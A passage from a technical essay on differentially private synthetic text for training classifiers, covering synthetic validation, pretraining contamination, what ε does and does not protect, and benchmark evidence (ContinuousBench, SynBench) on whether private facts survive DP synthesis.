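A classifier that trains for too long on synthetic text may keep learning patterns peculiar to the generator after it has stopped learning anything useful. Its accuracy would then level off or fall on a real validation set but can keep rising on a synthetic one, so the university trains for longer than it should. Kurakin and colleagues stopped training once validation accuracy no longer rose, but their results don't show how much this rule lowered accuracy on real reviews.

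A synthetic validation score can also get too high to be informative. *Towards Generalizable Mapping of Hedges and Linear Woody Features* (2026) describes a model trained on 44,720 synthetic examples to find hedges in images of the German landscape. Training was set to stop when the F1 score on synthetic validation images failed to improve by 0.01 within two passes through the data. It stopped after about six passes, with an F1 of 0.995. Because F1 cannot exceed 1, a further improvement of 0.01 was impossible, so the rule would have stopped training even if the model was still improving on real images.

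*Synthetic Data as Validation* (2023) successfully used synthetic CT scans for validation. It added artificial tumours to scans of healthy people and used these scans to choose among versions of a tumour detector saved during training. The chosen versions tended to work well on scans from new sources, whereas choosing with a small set of real tumours from the original source was less reliable. But the synthetic scans were used for validation so that all the annotated real scans could be used for training. A detector trained on real tumours can't learn the peculiarities of the generated ones, so its validation score is more trustworthy than the university's.

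The same distinction matters for estimates of accuracy. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) argues that synthetic data can help estimate a model's error, and cites earlier work that predicted a model's test error with data from generators trained on the same training set as the model. In that work too, the model was not trained on the generator's output.

### Validation texts from another generator

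If the shared generator is the problem, the university could validate on texts from a different one. Van Breugel and colleagues trained several generators from different random starting points and tested each classifier on data from the generators it hadn't learned from. With five generators, this method ranked all seven classifiers for the prostate cancer data correctly. In the experiment on five datasets, the average estimate fell from 0.841 to 0.711, slightly below the true 0.738.

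With DP, the generators would have to share the privacy budget. For the IMDB run at a total of ε = 1, the noise multiplier calculated with the DP-SGD accounting formula rises from about 2.4 to 3.3 for two generators and to 5.2 for five. The hospital could instead train two generators on separate halves of its patients. Each could use the full ε because no patient is in both halves, but halving the data doubles the lowest achievable noise. Two generators finetuned from the same language model would also share whatever patterns it learned in pretraining. Van Breugel and colleagues worked without DP and mainly with tables, so it is unclear whether the method's benefits outweigh these drawbacks for DP text.

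Public language models could write validation texts without using any privacy budget, as long as their prompts contain no private notes. In *RoSE*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea for choosing among six language models as generators. They trained a classifier on each model's text, scored it on text from the other five, and chose the model whose classifier had the best average score. This found the best generator in 20 of 33 combinations of task and language. The average loss was 0.76 points of F1, compared with 2.52 for always choosing the largest model, even though the rank correlation was only mildly positive.

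The method relied on prompts with ten human-written examples per label. Without those examples, each of three simpler measures was a better way to choose a generator. The hospital can't put real notes into the prompts without weakening its privacy guarantee, but its doctors could make up a few.

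## What if the generator saw the private data during pretraining?

The privacy guarantee covers finetuning but not the generator's pretraining. Kurakin and colleagues therefore make it conditional on the pretraining data and the private data having no records in common. If the two overlap, which is called contamination, the generator can reproduce private text that it memorised before anyone added noise. Contamination also makes the classifiers' scores overstate how well the pipeline would work on data that the generator had never seen.

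### What ε leaves out

Let θ(W) be the generator's weights after pretraining on a web corpus W, and let A(θ, D) be private finetuning of those weights on the hospital's notes D. If D′ is D without one patient's note, DP-SGD guarantees that

P[A(θ(W), D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(θ(W), D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same θ(W) appears on both sides. If the note was also in W, removing it changes the starting weights to θ(W′), and the theorem doesn't compare A(θ(W), D) with A(θ(W′), D′). Ordinary pretraining uses no clipping or noise, so nothing limits that difference. The finetuning guarantee still holds, but it only hides whether the hospital used the note for finetuning and doesn't prevent the generator from reproducing the note.

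Contamination can raise the scores in two ways. A generator that learned many of the private texts during pretraining has less left to learn from noisy gradients. If its pretraining data also included the test texts, it may generate near-copies of them, so the classifier in effect trains on the test data.

It takes a lot of test exposure to raise a score noticeably. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of unfamiliar reviews right and every memorised one, and that the generator has memorised a share c of the test set. The measured accuracy is then

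0.9 · (1 − c) + c = 0.9 + 0.1c

For a gain of one percentage point, c has to be 10%, or 2,500 of IMDB's 25,000 test reviews.

### GPT-2 and the film reviews

The three groups that implemented the pipeline in 2022 all started from GPT-2 or a smaller model distilled from it. OpenAI collected GPT-2's pretraining text, WebText, from pages that Reddit users linked to. It never released the text but published a list of the most common websites in it. Kurakin and colleagues found from this list that WebText included 183,080 pages from IMDB and 36,188 from Yelp. An IMDB page may contain many reviews or just a cast list, so these counts don't show how many reviews were in WebText.

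They then searched part of a public imitation of WebText for the reviews in the IMDB dataset and found 136 of them across the training and test sets. They traced one test review to an IMDB page that a Reddit user had linked to in 2017, early enough for WebText to include it.

These 136 reviews are less than 0.3% of the dataset. Even if all were test reviews, the formula above gives a gain of only 0.05 points. The real overlap may be much larger, but nobody can measure it without the original WebText. General familiarity with IMDB probably helped GPT-2 more than copies of particular reviews. That would fit the high accuracy Mattern and colleagues reached after finetuning on only 25 reviews, although general knowledge about films would have helped too.

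Kurakin and colleagues conclude that the overlap invalidates the earlier papers' guarantees. This is right for any review that was in WebText, but a review that wasn't keeps its protection, because removing it from the private data doesn't change the starting weights.

### Cutting the overlap out

Kurakin and colleagues avoided the problem by pretraining their own generator on text from The Pile, a large public corpus. They prepared the text as follows:

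1. They converted The Pile and the three datasets they treated as private (IMDB, Yelp and AGNews) into tokens.
2. They built a suffix array for each collection. This is a list of every position in the text, sorted by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. Passages that begin alike end up next to each other, so a program can find a passage without reading the whole collection.
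3. They used the arrays to find every sequence of at least 50 tokens that occurred both in The Pile and in one of the datasets.
4. They cut these sequences out of The Pile and kept the rest of each document.
5. They converted the tokens back into text and pretrained the generator on it from scratch.

This removes more than deleting the IMDB dataset from The Pile would, because it also catches a review that someone quoted on a blog.

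The main drawback is the expense of pretraining. It took about 400 billion tokens, about 3,500 times as many as the finetuning run on IMDB, which processes at most 115 million (220 updates with 1,024 reviews of up to 512 tokens each). An organisation with a new private dataset would have to repeat the pretraining, and few hospitals could afford even one run.

The search also misses paraphrases, translations and copies with one word in every 40 changed. It can't detect texts shorter than 50 tokens. This hardly matters for film reviews, but 90% of the posts in PsyTAR, one of the datasets in *SynBench*, have about 34 tokens or fewer.

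### How much does exposure raise the scores?

*SynBench* offers two kinds of evidence, the first of which is a comparison across datasets. It searched for exact copies of each dataset's private training texts in RedPajama, a public corpus that stands in for Llama's unpublished pretraining data. It then compared the share of texts found there with the dataset's best MAUVE score at any ε from 0.5 to 4. Datasets with more overlap tended to have higher scores (Spearman correlation 0.76, p = 0.04).

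Given its size and its p-value of 0.04, this correlation was probably computed over only about seven datasets, and text length could explain much of the pattern. Short texts are more likely to have an exact match on the web, and they are easier to imitate. Under DP, the finetuned generator's best MAUVE scores were 0.18 to 0.42 on PsyTAR, HoC and DMSAFN, whose texts average 19 to 37 tokens. Its best scores were at most 0.02 on N2C2'08, LC37FND and ASYLAX, whose texts average 836 to 2,326 tokens.

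The second kind of evidence is an experiment with OLMo-2, whose developers have published its pretraining data. The team searched that data for every HoC training sentence and found 58% of them. They then formed two pools of sentences. The first has 5,360 sentences that appeared in the second stage of pretraining, each in a document with at least one other HoC sentence. The second has 4,299 sentences that the team did not find anywhere in the data.

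From these pools they drew private training sets of 4,000 sentences, with the share of exposed sentences rising from 0% to 100% in steps of one percentage point. They drew three sets at each share and finetuned a generator on each set at ε = 4, for a total of 303 generators. They trained two types of classifier on each generator's output, three times each. In the table, 0% is random guessing and 100% is the score of the same classifier trained on the 4,000 real records. The figures come from straight lines they fitted to the results.

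| Classifier | No exposed sentences | All sentences exposed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedBERT, average run | 41.9% | 43.2% | 1.3 |
| BiomedBERT, best run | 43.7% | 45.2% | 1.5 |
| BioLinkBERT, average run | 39.4% | 42.8% | 3.4 |
| BioLinkBERT, best run | 42.9% | 45.4% | 2.5 |

The gains are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. The largest, 3.4 points on this scale, is about 2.3 points of ordinary micro-F1. The classifiers reach about 40% even when the generator had seen none of the training sentences, so most of what they learned did not depend on that exposure. The team left out 162 of the 909 BioLinkBERT runs because those classifiers never predicted any hallmark. Counting these runs as zero doesn't remove the effect.

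The experiment varies only exposure to the training sentences. If OLMo-2 also saw many of the test sentences, all 303 generators shared that advantage, so the gains in the table don't include it.

*SynBench* states that its comparisons across datasets do not isolate the causal effect of exposure. It calls its OLMo-2 experiment "fully controlled", which is a slight overstatement. The experiment set the share of exposed sentences but did not randomize which sentences OLMo-2 saw in pretraining. The exposed sentences may come from more widely available papers and be more typical of the field, which would make them easier to learn from even if OLMo-2 had never seen them. In the other OLMo-2 results, higher overlap did not go with better classifiers. Classifiers for the two datasets with the most overlap, DMSAFN and EURLEX, stayed close to the majority-class baseline at ε = 2.

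Contamination may also distort comparisons between methods. With Llama, LoRA beat full finetuning at every ε on two datasets with no detected overlap, but mostly did worse on two datasets with overlap. The team suggest, as one possible explanation, that updating all the weights brings back memorised text more effectively. Four datasets with wide error bars are weak evidence, but if the explanation is right, a contaminated benchmark could lead a hospital to choose the wrong finetuning method for its unpublished notes.

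### Is text on the web public?

Even without contamination, the generator may have memorised text about people unconnected to the hospital. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) argue in *Position* that such text can be sensitive even if anyone can find it online. Their main example is Peter W., a real person whose phone number, postal address and email address GPT-2 can reproduce. They imagine a company that finetunes GPT-2 on its users' messages at ε = 0.1 and advertises the model as privacy-preserving. If Peter W. complained, the company could only answer that he had once included his details in a report to the government, so they weren't in the data it promised to protect.

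Pretraining data can include text that its writers never meant to publish. GPT-2's pretraining data also included a log of several thousand chat messages on sensitive political and social topics, and the people who wrote them probably didn't know that anyone had recorded them.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that training on text that is already online can cause further harm, because a model makes the text easier to find and carries it into new settings. Doxing harms people in a similar way, by collecting details that were already public. They also fear that calling such models private will damage trust in DP where it covers everyone's data, as in a census. If a stranger's phone number from the pretraining data turned up in the hospital's synthetic notes, the stated ε would still be correct, even though it gave the stranger no protection.

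A common reply is that truly internal data, such as hospital notes, isn't on the web. This largely answers the worry about the hospital's own patients, apart from exceptions such as a published case report, but it doesn't address the case of Peter W. It also raises the question of how much pretraining on web text can help with data unlike anything on the web.

Tramèr and colleagues describe two possible worlds. In "Transfermania", public data covers sensitive tasks well, and in "Privacyland" it barely covers them. They argue that we can't tell from the usual benchmarks which world we live in, because the "private" data in them comes from the same sources as the public data, even when no record is in both. CIFAR-10, a set of small images from the web, is an extreme case. OpenAI's CLIP model classifies 96.2% of its images correctly without any training on the dataset, which amounts to ε = 0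 and leaves little room for private training to improve accuracy.

The evidence from sensitive data is mixed. Tramèr and colleagues cite a model trained on web images that scored just above chance on a medical dataset. They also cite later work in which private finetuning on chest X-rays came close to the best non-private results, though that work didn't compare it with training from scratch. For text, the best example is the county's child protection notes that Ramesh and colleagues used, which had never been public. At ε = 8, performance fell much more on these notes than on film reviews, but it didn't collapse as it did on HoC.

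Tramèr and colleagues also object that the best pretrained models are too large for people's own devices, so users have to send their data to a cloud service. The pipeline mostly avoids this problem because only the generator has to be large, and the classifier trained on its output can be small enough to run on a phone.

### Comparing the remedies

If a model's training corpus is published, as OLMo-2's is, the hospital can check it for contamination. The hospital should run the search on its own computers, because an online search service would receive the text of its notes. It can then leave exposed notes out of the test set, but the model has still been trained on them, and exact matching still misses the same cases as before. Sun and colleagues also warn that a mostly open model may have been trained on the data in a later stage that its developers did not publish.

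For benchmarks, Sun and colleagues recommend datasets that researchers can obtain only under an agreement. This makes exposure less likely but doesn't rule it out. PsyTAR requires such an agreement and still appears to overlap with web text, perhaps because its texts were originally social media posts.

Notes written after the generator's last training date can't have been in its training data, unless they repeat older text. But if the hospital uses only these notes, it loses most of its data. If its 100,000 notes span ten years and the generator is a year old, only about 10,000 notes are recent enough, and the lowest achievable noise in finetuning rises tenfold. Invented records also avoid contamination if their writers keep them offline until the test. Invented records and benchmarks built from fresh facts are useful for testing a method, but they can't replace the real notes in finetuning.

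The only remedy that limits leakage from the pretraining data itself is to pretrain with DP as well. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion weights, at its release the largest open model trained with DP from the start. The model's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If the hospital finetuned this model at ε = 1, a note that appeared once in the pretraining data and once in the finetuning data, and fitted into one sequence, would have a total guarantee of ε = 3, whereas it would have none with an ordinary generator.

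The guarantee is weaker for text that appears more often. The pretraining mixture could include a document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. Under the simple group privacy rule, the guarantee for seven copies is only ε = 14, with δ at about 0.00002. Peter W.'s phone number could also appear on many pages.

In practice, Sinha and colleagues detected no memorisation. They prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples, and it never continued with the next 50, even allowing for small differences. Every earlier Gemma model trained without DP had memorised some samples.

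The drawback is a much weaker model. The table compares it with Gemma 3, a newer Google model of the same size, and with the largest GPT-2. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge. The last two rows show average FactScores from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026). A FactScore is the percentage of statements in a model's text that are accurate.

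| Test | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| FactScore, AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| FactScore, science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Sinha and colleagues put VaultGemma's overall usefulness at the level of non-private models from about five years earlier. Some of its gap to Gemma 3 comes from its older Gemma 2 design and training data rather than from DP. Still, private finetuning gave much better results with Gemma 3 than with GPT-2, so starting from a model at roughly GPT-2's level would probably make the synthetic notes worse. VaultGemma was also trained on sequences of only 1,024 tokens, much shorter than the average MIMIC discharge summary.

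For notes that have never left the hospital, it is therefore more practical to use a model with an open pretraining corpus and search that corpus locally. DP pretraining is more attractive when the private texts may already be online, as customer reviews or forum posts may be, or when the hospital also wants to limit what its synthetic notes can reveal about strangers.

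## Does a high test score show that the private data contributed anything?

A generator that was never trained on a hospital's notes may still have learned a lot about medicine and how doctors write from other text. A classifier trained on its output can then score well on real notes even if private finetuning added almost nothing. Liu and colleagues designed ContinuousBench, published in June 2026, to rule out three causes of such misleading scores. First, the classifier may have been able to do the task before training on the synthetic text. Second, text in the right style may raise the score even when its content is wrong. Third, a strong generator may transfer its general knowledge to a weaker classifier, which researchers call distillation.

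### Tasks that need no training

Liu and colleagues tested how much the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 still has to learn on the usual benchmarks, first giving it only a prompt and then training it on different versions of each dataset. IMDB and Yelp have two classes here, and OpenReview has five. The scores are accuracies on real texts.

| Dataset | No training | DP synthetic, ε = 10 | Non-private synthetic | Real |
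|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.2% | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| Yelp | 95.5% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| OpenReview | 51.3% | 55.4% | 57.9% | 61.9% |

Gemma 3 gets 94.2% on IMDB without fine-tuning on the reviews. Kurakin and colleagues' BERT reached 93.7% in 2023, on a somewhat different test set, after ordinary training on 22,500 real reviews. Gemma 3 may have read many of these reviews in pretraining, but telling praise from complaint is a general skill it would probably have without them.

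It would be easy to report the IMDB result as a success, because the DP synthetic reviews give 99% of the accuracy that real reviews give. But a prompt alone gives 97% of it. A fairer measure is the share of the possible gain that the synthetic text recovers:

recovered share = (synthetic − no training) / (real − no training)

A share of 0 means the classifier learned nothing useful from the synthetic text, and a share of 1 means the synthetic text was as good as the real text. Liu and colleagues don't calculate this share, but their scores for DP text give about 0.61 on IMDB, 0.77 on Yelp and 0.39 on OpenReview.

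The share is very sensitive to noise when there is little to gain. On IMDB, the scores for no training and for training on real data differ by only 2.8 points, or 140 of the 5,000 test reviews. A DP score half a point lower would give a share of 0.43, and one half a point higher would give 0.79. If we treat the sampling errors in the three scores as independent, the share has a standard error of about 0.12. The true standard error is probably a little smaller because all three scores come from the same reviews, but this estimate leaves out variation between training runs. On OpenReview, the difference is almost four times as large, but the share is hardly more precise, with a standard error of about 0.11, because the test set has only 2,798 texts and accuracies near 50% vary more.

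The prompt for the untrained model matters even more, because a careless one makes the private data look more valuable than it is. The 94.2% comes from the best prompt Liu and colleagues tried. With the same wording and three example reviews, the average fell to 85.7%. Using that figure as the baseline would raise the recovered share on IMDB from 0.61 to 0.90 without any change to the synthetic reviews.

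On OpenReview, the training settings also differed. Gemma 3 trained for three epochs on the real reviews and two on the synthetic ones, and the learning rate was ten times higher for the real reviews. These differences, rather than text quality, may explain some of the gap between 55.4% and 61.9%.

### Right style, wrong content

A synthetic film review with the wrong plot, director and cast can still be a good training example for a sentiment classifier. The classifier only needs words like "tedious" and "superb" to appear under the right labels, in prose that reads like a review. Scores for next-word prediction and for the similarity of two text collections can also improve when only the style is right.

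This may not matter to the university group that wants to flag drug reactions. If a synthetic note names the wrong drug as the cause of a rash, the classifier can still learn from it how doctors describe a rash. But someone who reads the notes to find out which drugs cause rashes would be badly misled, and a high classification score would not reveal the errors.

### Strong teachers and weak students

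Distillation is hard to rule out in most of the published results, as it was in the 2023 experiment. Newer data does not solve this problem. In *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, Ma and Rajtmajer (2026) collected Reddit posts about financial hardship from January 2024 to March 2025. Most of the posts are too recent to have been in the training data of GPT-4 or Phi-4, two of the model families they considered. But they measured usefulness by training a small BERT to predict words, using text generated by much larger models such as Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1, so distillation could still have raised the score.

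In their results, accuracy at ε = ∞ ranged from 25.3% to 35.9% depending on which language model generated the text, even though the private posts, the method and the small BERT were the same. GPT-2 gave the highest score and DeepSeek-R1 the lowest, although DeepSeek-R1 was the strongest generator. A reader who saw only one of these scores could not tell how much the private posts contributed to it.

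When the generator and the student are the same model, the student can't gain knowledge from a stronger teacher. It might still benefit from practising the task on its own text, so an improvement alone doesn't prove that the private data contributed.

### What could the generator do before finetuning?

The most direct check is to sample synthetic text from the same generator before private finetuning, and train the same classifier on it. Let N be the score without training, S the score with DP synthetic text, and S₀ the score with text from the generator before finetuning. Then

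S − N = (S₀ − N) + (S − S₀)

The first bracket is the part of the gain that needs no private data, and the second is the part that private finetuning added. For Gemma 3 on IMDB, the total gain is 1.7 points. If S₀ turned out to be 95.7%, the 40,000 private training reviews would have contributed only 0.2 of those points.

Mattern and colleagues' run with 25 IMDB reviews comes close to this control. It reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for the run with 5,000 reviews, so more than four fifths of the improvement over guessing needed almost no private data.

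The untrained generator used as the control needs an ordinary instruction, such as to write a negative film review of about 200 words. If it is instead given an invented tag it has never seen, such as "[imdb] [negative]", it will produce useless text. The private reviews will then seem to have contributed more than they did, because training on them taught the other generator what the tag means.

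Some papers report such a control. *Struct-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for structured private text, includes a method called Instruction Following, in which a language model writes samples from a description of the required format. This method uses no private data, so its ε is 0. The benchmark compares DP finetuning with this method as a floor and with non-private finetuning as a ceiling. *DP-RFT* (2026) trains a generator by reinforcement learning without showing it the private texts. One of its baselines is synthetic text from the same model before that training, and the paper uses the same amount of synthetic text for each method.

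*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* shows how much a good control can change the interpretation of a test score. It tests the generator itself rather than a classifier trained on its text. The generator is GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights whose pretraining data ends in 2020. It was finetuned on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics and 231 on science topics, all added to Wikipedia after that date. GPT-J then wrote articles on these topics, and an automatic checker measured the percentage of their statements that were accurate.

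| Generator | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Finetuned on older articles only, no DP | 30.3% | 52.6% |
| Finetuned with the new articles, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Finetuned with the new articles, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Finetuned with the new articles, no DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |

On science topics, the model scored 52.1% before finetuning, 53.5% after finetuning at ε = 8, and 56.1% after finetuning without privacy. Private finetuning therefore achieved only about a third of the gain possible without privacy, though the two final scores look close. On AI topics, the model did slightly worse after finetuning at ε = 8 than before.

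Finetuning can teach a model both how to write a Wikipedia article from a title and what the new articles contain. The model in the second row was trained on older articles, so it learned only the first. Compared with this model, the generator with ε = 8 gained a little on AI topics. The averages have confidence intervals of roughly four points either way, so these small differences are uncertain, but they are still far more informative than the private score alone.

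### Facts that no model could know

ContinuousBench uses questions that a model can answer only if it has learned from the private texts. Each release contains a collection of texts and questions with short answers. A research group makes a DP synthetic version of the texts, and a standard program trains a model on it and tests the model with the questions. The generator and the tested model start from the same pretrained weights. The benchmark also requires scores for the model without further training, after training on real text, and after training on non-private synthetic text.

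One of its two collections, Geminon, describes 600 fictional creatures modelled on Pokémon. A program draws each creature's types, strengths, height and weight at random, following the statistics of real Pokémon. Google's Gemini models invent the names and write the articles, which include encyclopedia entries, field notes and comparisons of two creatures. One creature, Boreling, is an ice type with an HP (health) of 69. A typical question is what Boreling's HP is, which no model could have learned before the benchmark existed.

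For most of the creatures, about 200 separate articles state each fact. The benchmark needs this repetition because DP should hide anything that only one record contains, so rewarding a generator for revealing such facts would reward leaks. But if hundreds of independent records contain a fact, a generator can in principle learn it without depending much on any single record.

The other collection, News, contains real English articles from September 2025, after Gemma 3's training data ends. One question is who the match referee was when India played Pakistan in cricket's Asia Cup on 14 September. The answer is Andy Pycroft.

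Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 39.7% of the candidate questions correctly without seeing any articles, so a recent date alone would not have made the questions hard. Liu and colleagues suggest that it often guessed from older associations. For example, a model might guess Netflix when asked which company held a party for the 2025 Emmy Awards. They removed the questions that Gemini answered correctly and those that were ambiguous, which left 2,604 of 4,468.

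They also estimated how many articles support each answer. For every question, they retrieved the 1,000 most similar articles and gave them one at a time to a smaller Gemini model. An article counted as support if the model answered correctly when given it. The main test uses the 560 questions with at least 200 supporting articles.

### The results on new facts

Liu and colleagues used Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights for both roles and about 200,000 articles from each collection. The table also includes a model they trained with DP directly on the real articles.

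| What the model trained on | Geminon | News |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| DP synthetic articles, ε = 10 | 2.9% | 19.6% |
| DP synthetic articles, ε = 100 | 3.8% | 25.9% |
| Real articles with DP, ε = 10 | 2.5% | 21.3% |
| Real articles with DP, ε = 100 | 4.3% | 27.5% |
| Non-private synthetic articles | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Real articles without DP | 96.4% | 70.4% |

Synthetic text can carry new facts, since non-private synthetic articles recover 96% of the possible gain on Geminon and 91% on News. With DP at ε = 10, the share falls to 2% on Geminon and 10% on News. Even at ε = 100, which offers almost no formal protection, the shares are only 3% and 21%.

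These shares are much more reliable than those for IMDB. On News, the scores with no training and with training on real data differ by 56 points, so an error of half a point changes the share by less than 0.01. Although News has only 560 questions and IMDB has 5,000 reviews, the standard error of the share at ε = 10 is about 0.04 on News, a third of the value for IMDB.

The DP scores in the table come from the detailed results in the paper's appendix. The main text gives different scores at ε = 100 and ε = 10, with 13.7% and 3.86% for Geminon, and 20.55% and 5.79% for News. The appendix is more likely to be right. Two separate breakdowns there give the same News scores, and a short project summary by Liu and colleagues also gives about 4% for Geminon and 26% for News at ε = 100. The main text's 13.7% for Geminon matches a run with a smaller generator and a more lenient scoring rule. The choice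 of scores hardly affects the conclusion for Geminon, but it changes the one for News. The main text's 5.79% would mean that training on DP text made the model much worse than no training, whereas the appendix's 19.6% means that it helped a little.

### Where do the facts get lost?

The generator could fail to learn a fact from the private articles, or it could learn the fact but fail to reproduce it in the synthetic text. The scores for direct DP training are strong evidence for the first explanation. On News, a model trained privately on the real articles scores only 1.6 points higher than one trained on DP synthetic articles, at either value of ε. On Geminon, the two are within half a point of each other. Without DP, a model trained on synthetic text scores about 4 or 5 points lower than one trained on the real text.

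Liu and colleagues conclude that both private learning and synthesis need to improve. Their results suggest that private learning is by far the bigger problem, because synthesis cannot lose facts that the generator never learned. The results also include a comparison missing from the 2023 experiment, in which the same model is used in both roles, and there the advantage of synthetic text over direct DP training disappears.

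Private Evolution, the method behind AUG-PE, fails for the simpler reason that it can only select from texts an unmodified model can already write. At ε = 10 with a 1-billion-weight model, it scored 0.2% on Geminon and 9.2% on News, slightly below the same model without training. Its synthetic articles describe creatures that don't exist in Geminon, and one says Taylor Swift was born in Wales. Yet AUG-PE had the best scores on four of the nine specialist datasets in *SynBench*. A method can therefore do well on classification even if it can't teach a model new facts.

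### How many records does a fact need?

The number of articles supporting each News question varies widely, and this has a large effect. Each row of the table includes the questions in the rows below it.

| Supporting articles | Questions | No training | DP, ε = 10 | DP, ε = 100 | Non-private synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 1,415 | 8.3% | 11.3% | 13.9% | 42.7% | 53.9% |
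| 200 or more | 560 | 14.1% | 19.6% | 25.9% | 65.5% | 70.4% |
| 400 or more | 266 | 14.7% | 25.2% | 36.5% | 80.5% | 83.5% |
| 600 or more | 133 | 16.5% | 28.6% | 47.4% | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| 800 or more | 54 | 16.7% | 40.7% | 63.0% | 94.4% | 88.9% |

With 800 or more supporting articles, DP text recovers about a third of the possible gain at ε = 10 and almost two thirds at ε = 100. The last row has only 54 questions, so each DP score could easily be off by 7 points or more, but the scores rise steadily through the whole table. DP synthesis transmits new facts if enough records contain them, but it needs far more records than non-private training does.

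*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* supports this with experiments that controlled how often a fact appeared in the training data. A fact had to appear several times before a DP model learned it. Under stricter privacy budgets, the model didn't learn even the facts that appeared most often in the experiments.

The number of records that contain the relevant information also helps explain why classification is so much easier. Half of the reviews in IMDB are negative, while only about one article in a thousand in the Geminon collection states Boreling's HP. DP-SGD makes that fact hard to learn for the same reason it makes a rare diagnosis hard to learn, which is that few records contain it.

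Geminon is harder than News even for facts with similar support. News questions usually link things the model already knows, such as a cricket official and a tournament, while Geminon questions link an invented name to an arbitrary number, and hundreds of other creatures have similar numbers. One of the few features that models partly learned from DP text was the creature's classification, which is easier to guess because an ice creature may well be called a "Frost Geminon".

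To check privacy, Liu and colleagues also included 120 creatures that each appear in only one article. After training on DP text, the 4-billion-weight model answered 0.8% of questions about them correctly, about the same as without training. DP should produce this result, but the check is weak because training on the real articles without any privacy protection raised the score only to 5.0%, so there was hardly any memorisation for DP to prevent.

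### Is clipping to blame?

Liu and colleagues suggest that gradient clipping may explain why DP text loses facts. Surprising words, such as invented names and exact numbers, produce large gradients, so articles full of them would lose influence in the same way as notes about unusual diseases.

Clipping can't be the whole explanation. It shortens an article's gradient without changing its direction, so the article's facts and style keep their relative weights.

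Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, provide a partial test by separating the effect of clipping from that of noise. They finetuned four small language models on about 83,000 examples, including 800 email addresses and phone numbers that each appeared between 1 and 50 times. They trained each model in three ways: with ordinary finetuning, with clipping alone, and with full DP-SGD at ε = 5. They then prompted each trained model with the text that had preceded each address or number and checked whether the model reproduced the value. The table shows the lowest tested number of repetitions at which a model reproduced at least half of the values.

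| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping only | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 10 | 50 | never |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 10 | 20 | never |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 50 | 50 | never |
| VaultGemma, 1B | never | never | never |

Clipping alone made two of the models slower to learn repeated values, which supports the hypothesis. But only DP-SGD, which combines clipping with noise, stopped them from learning. None of the four models trained with it reproduced a single value, even after 50 repetitions. This suggests that noise causes much of the damage on Geminon too. The comparison is indirect, because Noor and colleagues repeated identical examples, while the Geminon articles state each fact in different words. Their study also used the same learning rate in all three conditions, which may not suit noisy training. A more direct test would be to finetune a generator on Geminon with clipping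 and no noise.

Noor and colleagues count it as a success when a model fails to learn a value from 50 examples, whereas Liu and colleagues count it as a failure when a model can't learn a fact from 200. Both judgements make sense, because a phone number in 50 notes about one patient is private, but a side effect in the notes of 200 patients is medical knowledge. DP-SGD applied to single notes doesn't distinguish these cases, because its effect depends only on the number of notes. Treating each patient as one unit would distinguish them, because the phone number would count once and the side effect 200 times.

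### Does this matter for an ordinary classifier?

A team that needs a small, cheap classifier may be happy to get one by distillation, but that is a poor justification for the private finetuning. If text from the unmodified generator works equally well, the organisation can skip the finetuning and avoid putting its records at any risk.

Recalling facts is also much harder than classifying texts. Yang, Band and colleagues, who studied how to add knowledge to pretrained models from small collections of documents, report that even without noise in training, a model has to see a fact in hundreds to thousands of different forms to learn it. Geminon's 200 articles per fact are near the lower end of this range, although non-private training on them works very well. A DP generator that fails on Geminon could still produce excellent training data for a sentiment classifier, as the Yelp scores show.

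The hospital's task is somewhere in between. Most descriptions of a bad drug reaction use language that any pretrained model knows. But suppose a drug released after the generator was pretrained causes an unusual kind of muscle pain, and 200 of the 100,000 notes mention it. The ContinuousBench results suggest that the synthetic notes would mostly lose the link between the drug and the pain. The university's classifier could then do well on familiar reactions but miss the new one, which the hospital most needs to find.

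Liu and colleagues treat factual recall as a minimum requirement and don't claim that their questions measure everything of value in a text collection. They assume that a method that loses facts found in hundreds of records will also lose subtler knowledge. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it. A model could learn a subtle pattern that runs through half of the records while missing a simple fact that appears in one in a thousand.

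### Would more data or better training help?

The main tests used about 200,000 articles and generators with at most 4 billion weights. Ponomareva and colleagues describe DP finetuning as the method that gives the best text when there is enough private data and computing power, so larger tests could well give better results. ContinuousBench already includes larger collections, such as the medium version of Geminon, which has a million articles and about 1,100 for each fact. At the same noise level, five times as many articles about each fact should make it much easier to learn.

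Using a larger generator looks less promising. On Geminon at ε = 100, the larger model scored 9.0% when trained on articles from the 1-billion-weight generator and 3.8% when trained on articles from the 4-billion-weight generator. On News, the larger generator was slightly better. These differences are much smaller than the gap between private and non-private text, which appears with every combination of generator size and model size.

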